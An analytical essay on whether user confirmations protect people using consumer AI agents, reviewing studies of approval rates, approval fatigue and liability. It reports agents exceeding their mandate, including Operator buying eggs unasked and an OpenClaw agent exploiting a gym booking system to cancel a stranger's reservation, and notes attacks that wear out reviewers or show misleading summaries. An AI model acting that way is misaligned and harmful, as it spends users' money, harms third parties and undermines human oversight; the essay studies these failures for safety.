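On 17 November 2026, Google renamed the agent Tasks in Gemini and made it free in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan. It had previously cost $19.99 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). People in those countries who would not have paid for an AI agent can now try one.

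In the United States, the agent can also pay through Google Pay. Clubic's *L’agent IA de Gemini peut désormais appeler le garagiste* and a Russian report on the launch, *Google открыла сотням миллионов пользователей доступ к бесплатному ИИ-агенту Gemini* (2026), both say that it should ask before placing an order, but that the user can set a spending limit and give approval in advance. According to auto browse's help page, the user had to finalise payments, whereas this agent can do so itself once the user has agreed, either at the time or beforehand.

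When the user approves a purchase in advance, she no longer sees the shop's page, the item or the total before the money is spent, which is what made the takeover useful. But a spending limit works even when she isn't paying attention, at least if the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it. A $20 limit would have stopped Operator from spending $31.43 on Fowler's eggs, but a $50 limit would not have. A spending limit also can't stop the agent from buying the wrong size of shoe if the price is within the limit.

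How much the agent can do on its own also depends on the shop. On Instacart, where Operator bought those eggs, Gemini fills the cart and leaves the user to place the order.

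## What studies show about people asked to approve actions

How much a confirmation helps depends on d, the chance that a user stops a harmful action when the agent asks about it. None of the three companies appears to have published a figure for d in its consumer agents. But researchers have studied for years how people respond to browser warnings and app permissions, and since 2025 several studies have had people supervise AI agents. The results range from people heeding about 90% of warnings to people stopping fewer than 15% of dangerous actions.

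### Browser warnings and phone permissions

The most encouraging evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported on more than 25 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to people in ordinary use. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, although the popular view was that everyone clicks through such warnings.

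Results were more mixed for SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify that its connection to a site is secure. Users continued past a third of these warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Continuing isn't always a mistake, since a harmless but misconfigured site can trigger the same warning. But the gap between the two browsers is too large to be explained by how users behave in general.

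A warning's design affects whether people heed it. Google later changed the look of Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Akhawe and Felt also advised designers to limit how many warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

Agents' confirmations are unlikely to work as well as the malware warnings. A browser shows a malware warning because it has detected a problem, and the user only has to believe the warning. An agent asks for confirmation because the action belongs to a category, such as purchases. It asks in the same way whether the order is right or wrong, so the user has to find any error herself.

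App permissions on early Android phones are a closer comparison. Before someone installed any app, harmless or not, Android listed what the app would be able to do, such as send text messages. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Of the survey respondents, 3% could answer all three questions about what permissions meant. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported in a talk that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know permissions existed.

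The Android screen described abilities rather than actions, and it appeared before the app had done anything, when the user was one tap away from something she wanted. Site permissions and plan approvals for agents share some of these problems. A request to place a $90 order is more concrete, so 17% is probably too low for that kind of confirmation.

### Lay users and a simulated assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to measuring d for lay users. The study analysed data from 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day that included email and a trip to the airport.

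The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them. One of the seven, for example, was reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The interface described every action in plain language, including the recipient, amount or data involved.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, an AI model had let 8 necessary actions through in advance, so these people decided on only 10, including all 7 excessive ones. The table shows how often each group approved an excessive action:

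| What the assistant proposed | Asked about all 18 actions | Asked about 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
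| All seven | 40% | 46% |

In the first group, d was therefore about 0.6. The phone call to the airport lowers this figure, and many people would be happy for an assistant to make that call. Without it, the group refused 68% of the excessive actions. That is still not very reassuring, because about a third of the group approved permanently deleting a file that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

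The participants refused selectively. In the first group, people refused 60% of the actions they arguably shouldn't have approved, while 94% of the necessary actions went ahead. They decided quickly, spending 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about 8 seconds each.

The second group faced 10 requests instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the excessive actions. The difference may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that modestly reducing the number of requests raises d, at least in a session that lasts a few minutes.

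A third group of 35 people wrote their own rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act. This group had the worst result, with about 60% of the excessive actions going ahead, compared with 40% in the first group.

The reason is that people chose "ask" in 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions the assistant asked them about. Some people who would have refused had presumably chosen "never" instead, so the 67% leaves out their refusals, but that can't explain why more excessive actions went ahead overall. Perhaps people who chose "ask" felt they had already taken a precaution, but Yan cautions that the study can't establish the cause. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs,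 so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well she is protected.

d was probably higher in this study than it would be in real use. Seven of the 18 requests were excessive, a far larger share than a usable agent would produce, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. They were also paid only to review the requests. On the other hand, they had no money or private messages of their own at stake, and might have looked harder if they had. The study is a single-author preprint, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies much on the exact figure.

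### When the website is trying to mislead

Yan's participants received truthful descriptions of each action. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising an agent on deceptive websites. The sites contained 16 kinds of "dark pattern", or design that manipulates visitors, such as boxes ticked in advance or important terms placed where few people look.

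Participants did some tasks themselves. For others, they watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the recording to imitate a request for confirmation, let it continue to approve, or skip ahead to object. Some of the results were:

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that favour the company by default | 33% | 80% |
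| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced people's susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show a reduction in only 10. Supervisors did worse in 2 tasks, and in the other 4 everyone avoided the manipulation either way. The percentages seem to come from about a dozen people per task, so each is rough. A pair of supervisor and Operator also presumably got credit for any trap that Operator avoided by itself, so the percentages aren't values of d.

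The improvement came largely from caution. Participants often ended the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This works, but in real life, unlike in a recording, the user would then have to do the errand herself.

When the agent stopped to ask for approval, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action before approving it. Between requests, they tended to accept whatever the agent did. So explicit requests do get attention, at least from people who know they are in a study and haven't already answered dozens of them.

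However, their attention was narrow. Supervisors reported not noticing a dark pattern in 66% of responses, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had chosen. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised they might be a smaller size. A user who checks this narrowly is unlikely to notice an attack that steers the agent's recommendation.

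### Finding mistakes in the agent's work

People who are familiar with agents can still miss their mistakes. In the first experiment of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with this kind of software, used the research system Magentic-UI. The researchers chose three tasks in which the agent sometimes went wrong and asked participants to think aloud. Participants still missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

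A later experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a new way of displaying the agent's steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A company that only asked users whether they liked such a display would probably conclude that its agent was safer.

In the original study of *Magentic-UI*, participants supervised three tasks at once, and several said they wouldn't mind a slow agent if they could run tasks in parallel while the system asked them about risky actions. Companies hope people will use agents this way. The study shows that users value confirmations as a convenience, but it doesn't show how well they judge one request while two other tasks are waiting.

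*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people work with an agent in a simulated environment on six everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The researchers varied how much users took part in writing the plan and carrying it out. The agent could work well when the plan was good and the user got involved during execution where necessary, but people easily put too much trust in a plan that only seemed plausible. For a consumer agent, this suggests that pressing "Start Task" on a sensible-looking plan is a poor substitute for checking the order when it is ready.

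### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments, which had 1,053 paid professional testers and found by far the lowest d. Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before running most commands.

A research vendor hired the testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it.

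The result also depended on how many requests a tester had already seen. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a drop consistent with habituation.

The decline may have a cause other than habituation. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Even if habituation explains the whole decline, it is only part of the problem, because about 83% of people approved the dangerous command when they had seen few requests. Some may have brought the habit of approving from other software.

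Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in a low figure for humans. The testers were also assigned to finish a coding task and had no code of their own to lose. Someone working on her own project would probably be more careful, but d would have to more than quadruple to match Yan's 0.6.

Yan's lay participants did much better than these professional testers, but the two groups reviewed such different requests that the comparison doesn't show lay users are better supervisors. The lay participants read plain sentences about bank records and lounge passes, and more than a third of the requests they saw were excessive. The testers read commands, nearly all of which were routine.

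Commands can be very hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", where approval authorises whatever code is in that file. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make the effect clear (a few reports fell into both groups). The reports show that both problems occur outside experiments, but they can't show how often users prevent damage because they only cover cases where something went wrong.

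With the 92% confirmation recall that OpenAI first reported for Operator, the formula implies that confirmations would prevent about 55% of the harmful errors if d is 0.6, and about 13% if d is 0.136. Both figures are far below the reduction of roughly 90% that OpenAI claimed.

An attacker could try to lower d. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that would wear a reviewer out with requests or show her a summary that looks harmless.

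### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click reflexively.

That may well be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. Most of the requests were harmless, so a careful user would also have approved most of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that Claude made fewer proposals worth refusing.

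Suppose an agent asks for approval once in each of 100 tasks, and 5 of the proposed actions are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 95% of the requests, while someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100%. Someone who catches 3 of the 5 harmful actions and makes no other mistakes would approve 97%, the same rate as Claude Code's users. If only 3 of the 100 actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

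If harmful actions are much rarer than that, as seems likely in routine programming, most refusals must be of harmless actions. People refuse those for many reasons, such as preferring a different approach. The approval rate then contains almost no information about d, so the experiment with a planted command, despite its flaws, is much more valuable than the usage data.

Anthropic reports that the same users who reject 3% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. Plans are rarer than permission requests, they describe something the user cares about, and objecting to one can improve the result. But a developer who rejects a plan may just want a different design and usually isn't preventing a disaster, so these rates don't mean that people are thirteen times better at catching harm in plans.

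### Doubling the harmless requests

Now suppose that the company makes its agent more cautious. It asks about 190 harmless actions instead of 95, while the 5 harmful ones stay the same. The table borrows its assumptions from Yan's first group, who refused about 60% of excessive actions and 6% of necessary ones and took 8 seconds per request:

| | 95 harmless requests | 190 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
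| Harmful requests | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful share of all requests | 1 in 20 | 1 in 39 |
| How often approving everything is correct | 95% | 97.4% |
| Time spent answering | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Harmful actions refused | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless actions refused | about 6 | about 11 |

The user does twice the work and is no safer, even on the generous assumption that she stays just as attentive. A larger share of her refusals are also mistakes, nearly four fifths in the second case compared with about two thirds in the first. Each mistaken refusal delays something she wanted done, which gives her good reason to conclude that approving is easier.

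If the extra requests also lower d from 0.6 to 0.5, an average of 2.5 harmful actions get through instead of 2, and the more cautious agent lets through more of them than the less cautious one.

Extra requests can be worthwhile when they catch harmful actions that the agent would otherwise have taken without asking. Suppose they raise confirmation recall, the share of harmful actions the agent asks about, from 90% to 100%. If users originally rejected 60% of the harmful actions they were asked about (d = 0.6), confirmations stopped 54% of all harmful actions. The extra requests therefore help only if d stays above 0.54. That is a small margin, given how far d seems to have fallen in Anthropic's experiment.

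*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of a limited budget of attention. It compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks its reviewer about 5 actions a day and one that asks about 500. A malicious action is easy to spot among the 5, but by the three-hundredth routine approval the reviewer is likely to keep clicking. The second system is plausible, since *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes people's decision to switch requests off partly to the prospect of answering hundreds in a session.

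### What people do as they gain experience

However attentive users are, they can't review actions they are never asked to approve. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

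Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, and it may be a sensible way to work on programming tasks. But users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or correct it (32%), followed by interrupting because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). They were mostly trying to get better work out of the agent, which doesn't establish that they would step in before a harmful action took effect. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with autonomy from the start.

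The method is harder to apply to consumer agents. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can recognise when a program is going wrong and can often restore an earlier version of their files. Someone whose agent is sending emails may not notice a mistake in time, and can't take an email back once the recipient has read it.

### What seems to raise d

Clear information about consequences probably helps the most. Yan's participants did fairly well with short descriptions that named the amount or the recipient. A visible mismatch with what the user wanted also helps. When Tang and colleagues' participants shopped for themselves and a site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% noticed and corrected it. They knew how many items they wanted, and the cart showed the wrong number. Users can make the same comparison when an agent's confirmation gives the quantity and the total.

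The evidence that people should see requests only rarely is decent, but less consistent than the usual claims about fatigue suggest. Cutting requests from 18 to 10 had no measurable effect in Yan's study, but people who had seen more than 50 did much worse in Anthropic's. A company is therefore unlikely to gain much by removing a few requests from a long session. It might gain more by reserving a distinct alert for when another safeguard has found something suspicious, since browser warnings of that kind worked well.

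Users need both time to check an agent's work and a basis for judging it. Eight participants in Tang and colleagues' study described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed what it did because the screen changed too fast. A pause solves that problem, but it doesn't explain the agent's choices, and thirteen participants had to guess why Operator had made the choices it did.

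Much of this is inference from studies of different people and different kinds of harm. None of the experiments with lay users followed them for weeks as they used an agent with their own money and accounts, when habituation would be most likely. These experiments also didn't test confirmation requests written by an agent under attack, which may be misleading.

There is also little evidence about people who depend more than most on the wording of a request, such as blind people. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for blind people, participants wanted the agent to explain its plans and confirm its assumptions before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or handling sensitive information. This preference doesn't show how many errors they would catch. When a request is vague, a sighted user can look at the shop's page behind it, but a blind user may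 have to rely on what the agent tells her unless she stops to explore the page with a screen reader.

OpenAI and Google could fill part of this gap, because they presumably have records of what consumers approve and refuse. Akhawe and Felt got their 25 million observations from similar records, which browsers were already keeping of how people responded to warnings. The large sets of approval data published so far come from Anthropic and mostly cover programmers.

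## Objections to making the lay user the final check, and the replies

The experiments described so far measure how well people catch an agent's errors. A confirmation is also meant to get the user's consent before the agent spends her money, speaks in her name or shares her data. Anthropic's first advice to developers treated these two purposes separately.

Confirmation works as error detection when the user stops an action she doesn't want, and as consent when she knows what the agent is about to do, is free to refuse, and agrees. She can consent to a bad purchase. If she approves a $90 pair of shoes and later sees them elsewhere for $60, the confirmation didn't save her money, but she did choose to buy them.

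Consent still requires some attention. A user who clicks "yes" without reading has had a chance to refuse, which has some value, but she hasn't meaningfully agreed to a particular size or price. Consent also fails if the agent doesn't ask, describes the action wrongly, or treats silence as approval. Fowler hadn't consented at all when Operator bought his eggs.

### Competence

Willison objected to browser agents partly because they leave security decisions to people who can't be expected to make them well. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published support for that premise, though not for his argument. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C wrote that even experienced web developers don't understand prompt injection well. He had noticed that many security professionals assumed it resembled SQL injection, an older attack in which someone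 types database commands into a web form.

SQL injection has a reliable fix, because a developer can make a database treat whatever a visitor types as data and never as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. He advises developers to focus on limiting what a misled system can do, using fixed rules that don't depend on a model.

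Malwarebytes, which sells security software to consumers, pointed out that this advice is for professionals and offered tips for everyone else, such as double-checking anything important that an agent tells them. Double-checking helps only if the user can recognise the problem.

The best reply to the objection from competence is that only the user knows what she wanted, so she can reject a resignation letter she never asked for without understanding how an injection works. But knowing what she wanted doesn't help her judge whether a login page is genuine, so the objection is strongest against relying on her to detect errors during an attack. It applies to her consent only when she can't understand the request. For example, a user who agrees to "grant access to your account" without knowing what the access includes hasn't given informed consent.

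David C also describes a rule that would spare users some of these decisions. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that had read a stranger's email would then be unable to send mail from the user's account, because the stranger can't. This would have prevented the resignation letter, but it would also prevent the agent from answering last night's emails. User confirmation could make those replies possible. The software would hold every outgoing message, regardless of the model's assessment, and the user would only have to decide whether she wanted to send it, which she can do much better than she can spot an injection.

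Official guidance supports part of this design. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, published joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an agent needs human approval. OpenAI wrote the confirmation policy for its agents but left the model to apply it, so it only partly follows the recommendation. Chrome's fixed list of sensitive sites comes closer to following it.

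The research firm Gartner went further in December 2025, telling companies' security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reported that one of Gartner's reasons was that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security.

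Gartner's reasons apply only partly to consumers. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) lists some of the Gartner analysts' worries, including agents that order the wrong office supplies or book the wrong flights, and employees who have an agent complete their mandatory security training. The training problem doesn't exist at home, and someone booking her own flight is well placed to notice the wrong date. The point about default settings probably matters more at home, where there is no security team to change them.

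According to DIGIT, the guidance that the NCSC and its partners issued in May sets a stricter test. An agent isn't ready for an organisation to deploy if the organisation can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. Few households would pass this test, but they also have less to lose than a power company, so it would be unreasonable to apply it to someone who wants help finding shoes. The test is fairer when the agent has access to that person's email and bank account.

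### Purpose

People use an agent to save attention, so a safeguard that needs their constant attention defeats the purpose. The AI Agent Index records that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT agent as a way to "offload complex tasks from start to finish". Futurism made a version of this objection when it complained that an agent that needs approval isn't much use.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's August 2026 advice distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves actions before they occur, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the agent and can intervene. Confirmation puts the user in the loop, while watch mode and Google's advice to monitor tasks put the user on the loop.

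If a shoe order takes ten minutes whether the user or the agent does it, a user who watches the agent throughout saves some clicks but no time. Answering one confirmation takes about 1% of that time, based on the 8-second average in Yan's first group. Even a user who spent a full minute checking the size, price and address would save nine minutes. The objection that oversight defeats the purpose of using an agent is therefore strong against monitoring but fairly weak against a single question at checkout.

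The objection regains some force when checking the result means redoing the work. A user who asked for the cheapest suitable shoes can't tell whether the agent missed a cheaper pair without searching the shops herself. She can still consent to buying the pair shown in the confirmation without knowing whether a cheaper suitable one exists.

Research on other automated systems supports the distinction. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites studies which found that pilots generally become less aware as automation increases, and that people cope badly when they suddenly have to take over in an emergency. Google's self-driving car programme gave up on cars that would hand difficult situations back to the driver because it didn't think it could reasonably solve this "handoff problem". A car can't wait for its driver to work out what is happening, but an agent can leave a pair of shoes in the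 cart until the user has time to look. These findings therefore apply to a user who must catch a wrong click as it happens, but much less to one who can answer a question when she is ready.

The reply holds only if the agent waits and someone is there to answer. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run their first experiments during office hours, when more people are available to oversee them, and move to nights and weekends once their controls have proved effective. By contrast, consumers can schedule Google's Spark from the start.

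### Responsibility

Another objection is that a click to confirm can shift the blame to the person with the least control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a stall that they should have been able to correct. News reports in the United States focused on the pilots' errors, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, so any failure after that is also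 treated as the pilot's.

Confirmation recall works similarly. If the agent asks and the user approves the wrong order, the agent's score doesn't drop, so the failure appears to be the user's alone.

Elish also gives an example involving ordinary consumers, Tesla's 2015 proposal to require drivers to "sign off" on an automatic lane change by using the turn signal. That year Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said its driving software was "not a case of abdicating responsibility".

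The human operator isn't always blamed. Software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press and lawsuits focused on the machine or its manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that something was wrong was that patients reported pain. Fowler's egg purchase was a similar case on a much smaller scale, since OpenAI accepted that its agent had made the mistake. If Operator had shown him its incorrect total and he had clicked "yes", it would have been easier to blame him for the charge.

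Public officials can end up in the same position as lay users. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used in government. He concluded that people can't provide the oversight most of these policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security and shift accountability from vendors and agency leaders to frontline staff. He draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that monitoring is an "impossible task" when an organisation has automated a job because the machine does it better.

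He has since made a related point about the staff who review automated decisions at online platforms. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that these reviewers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

These arguments concern people whose situations differ from a consumer's in several ways:

| | Pilot | Official overseeing an algorithm | Consumer with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
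| Training | Extensive | Usually some, in the subject of the decision | None |
| Who chose the system | The airline | The agency | Usually the user |
| Who suffers from an error | Everyone on board | Usually a member of the public | Usually the user, sometimes other people |
| Time to decide | Sometimes only seconds | Limited by the number of cases | As long as she needs, if the agent waits |
| What the person knows better than the machine | How to fly when the autopilot can't | Sometimes the details of a case | What she wants |

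As the last row shows, Green's argument applies only partly here. Bainbridge's "impossible task" does not fit checking an order well, because users know details such as their shoe size at least as well as the agent does. It fits spotting a prompt injection much better, since a company's classifiers can presumably do that better than most users.

The analogy is also weaker because a consumer can stop using the agent, while an official generally can't refuse to use the agency's algorithm. On the other hand, a pilot's training is some reason to hold her responsible for a mistake, and that reason doesn't apply to an untrained consumer.

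Elish wrote about public blame, mainly in the United States, and set legal liability aside. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after well-publicised accidents, and a wrong grocery order rarely gets that kind of attention. The user is probably more likely than anyone else to blame herself. Self-blame can still do harm because, as Elish points out, people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Someone who remembers clicking "approve" may not dispute a charge, even if the agent told her the wrong price.

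Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, rather than simply remove the oversight. This requirement applies to consumer agents better than most of his argument does. Under Green's standard, OpenAI would have had to test Operator's confirmations with real users before crediting them with a large reduction in risk.

### What the companies say about who answers for the agent

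Google holds users responsible for what Gemini does, according to its help page for auto browse. Anthropic's safety guide for Claude in Chrome similarly says that users "remain responsible for all browser actions" Claude performs for them, including messages, purchases, and any access or changes to data.

Anthropic's list also includes complying with other websites' terms of service, such as any restrictions on automated access. To follow this strictly, a user who wants to compare three shops would first have to read all three shops' terms. Hardly anyone will do this, so the clause is more useful for assigning blame than as a safeguard.

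OpenAI told users of ChatGPT agent that they were "always in control", which implies some responsibility without assigning it. The AI Agent Index lists the company's general terms and a separate policy for the agent.

Neither Google's nor Anthropic's statement on user responsibility is limited to actions the user has confirmed. Google makes her responsible for purchases on the same page where it warns that Gemini may buy something without permission. Under these rules she is responsible before she clicks, so the usual objection, that the click shifts responsibility to her, isn't quite right. The click adds evidence that she agreed.

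There is a reasonable argument for holding the user responsible first, since a shop needs to know whose order it has received and would be hard to run if customers could disown any purchase by blaming their software. But the shop's claim on the user doesn't settle whether the agent's maker should compensate her afterwards. It would be fairer to hold the maker responsible when its agent skips a required confirmation or misstates the price, and the user responsible when she approves a clear and accurate request. This would give the maker a reason to ensure that the agent asks for confirmation whenever it is required and words its requests clearly. The maker would also have to keep a record of exactly what the user saw.

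A statement on a help page doesn't necessarily settle the legal position either. On 9 March 2026, the UK's consumer and competition regulator published guidance for businesses that deploy agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The law firm also discusses a joint paper in which UK regulators said that one AI shopping assistant could raise concerns for four of them at once, across data protection, finance, online safety, and competition and consumer law. It is still unclear how they would divide the blame for a mistaken order that a user had approved.

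### People who never see the request

In most of the examples so far, the person harmed is the user. But when an agent emails the wrong Alex, the user's approval doesn't protect Alex or anyone whose details are in the email.

In August 2026, an Australian named Andrew described how his agent had harmed a stranger after he asked it to get him into a morning class at his gym. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) recounts how the agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by cancelling the spot of the person at the front of the waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, it couldn't.

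The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on Anthropic's Claude, so the case doesn't show how the three companies' own products would behave. Andrew also works in the AI industry, so he wasn't really a lay user. But the problem he ran into is more general. International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* gives no indication that anyone told the other gym member why the booking had disappeared.

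If the agent had asked Andrew, "Shall I cancel another member's place?", he would probably have refused, since he tried to reverse the cancellation. A less considerate user might have agreed, because the user stood to gain. Confirmation protects other people when their interests match the user's, as they do when an email is about to go to the wrong address, but when those interests conflict, the protection depends on the user's conscience.

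A clear question would also have changed who was to blame. The relevant offences under Australian law require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked for a place in a class. If he had approved a plain request to cancel a stranger's booking, he could much less easily have claimed not to know. Moving responsibility to the user seems fair then, because the user understood the harm and could have prevented it.

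The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the day after the story broke, in a notice to individuals and families as well as organisations. The agency told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also recommended that a human review, approve and monitor what agents do, particularly when other services or users may be involved.

Limiting agents to low-risk tasks is sensible, but booking a gym class sounds like a low-risk task. Engadget's writer wondered how Andrew could have been more responsible, short of asking the agent not to hack anything or remove anyone from a waiting list. A user can choose a low-risk goal and still be unable to foresee how an agent will pursue it. The gym's software supplier was in a better position to prevent the harm, by checking that each cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. That check would have worked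 even if the user had answered the agent's prompts carelessly.

Other people's privacy is harder to protect, because the agent may expose their information before there is anything to confirm. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic warns that these can include other people's private information. When Claude works with automatic approval, an automated check can also receive the latest screenshot and Anthropic can keep a copy, even though a friend whose message is on the screen hasn't agreed to any of this.

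Anthropic advises against using Claude on sites that contain other people's personal information. Read literally, this rules out almost every mailbox and probably most calendars and social networks. The UK's data protection regulator has raised related concerns about agents. Gillham and Luo (2026), in *Agentic AI*, list among them human oversight, "purpose creep" (an organisation starting to use data for something new) and data minimisation (using no more personal data than necessary). A user can't meet those concerns by clicking "yes", because she can consent only for herself.

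### One layer among several

The companies can fairly reply that critics judge confirmation as if it worked alone. Anthropic lists it as one of seven safeguards for Claude in Chrome, and reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in internal tests of the full set with Claude Opus 4.8. The joint guidance from the five countries also recommends overlapping safeguards, so that no single safeguard has to be reliable.

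User confirmation can be worthwhile even if people often miss things. If other safeguards stop most attacks, a user who catches half of the remaining ones halves the remaining harm, provided that the agent asks her. But those safeguards do less to prevent ordinary mistakes, and the user may be the only effective check on them.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the companies' statements on responsibility. If the user is only one of seven layers, it is odd to hold her responsible for everything that gets past all of them. Google has the same problem, since it describes a series of checks inside Chrome but tells users that these checks aren't meant to replace monitoring.

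There is some evidence that human review helps when other measures fail. *Cyber roundup*, from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage in a test case. ICAEW recommends that organisations train staff for their particular roles, using scenarios that involve AI. Consumers get no such training, so the result is better evidence of what people can do under good conditions than of what consumers will do.

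The remaining reply is that removing confirmations could leave the user with less control, depending on what replaces them. If the same agent just stops asking, the user loses the chance to refuse an order and saves only a little time. If the agent can't make payments, she is safer but has to finish the purchase herself. A spending limit is between the two, since she consents in advance to an amount but not to any particular item.

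Automated checks could replace much of the user's role in detecting errors, particularly attacks, where the objections from competence and purpose are strongest, but they can't replace her consent as easily. Software may be able to establish that a shop is genuine and that a pair of shoes is size 9, but the user may have decided since this morning that she doesn't want them.

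## 2026: automated reviewers take over part of the user's role

OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation and repeated the rules in its system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) says the company stopped training one fixed confirmation policy into the model and instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow the policy in its instructions.

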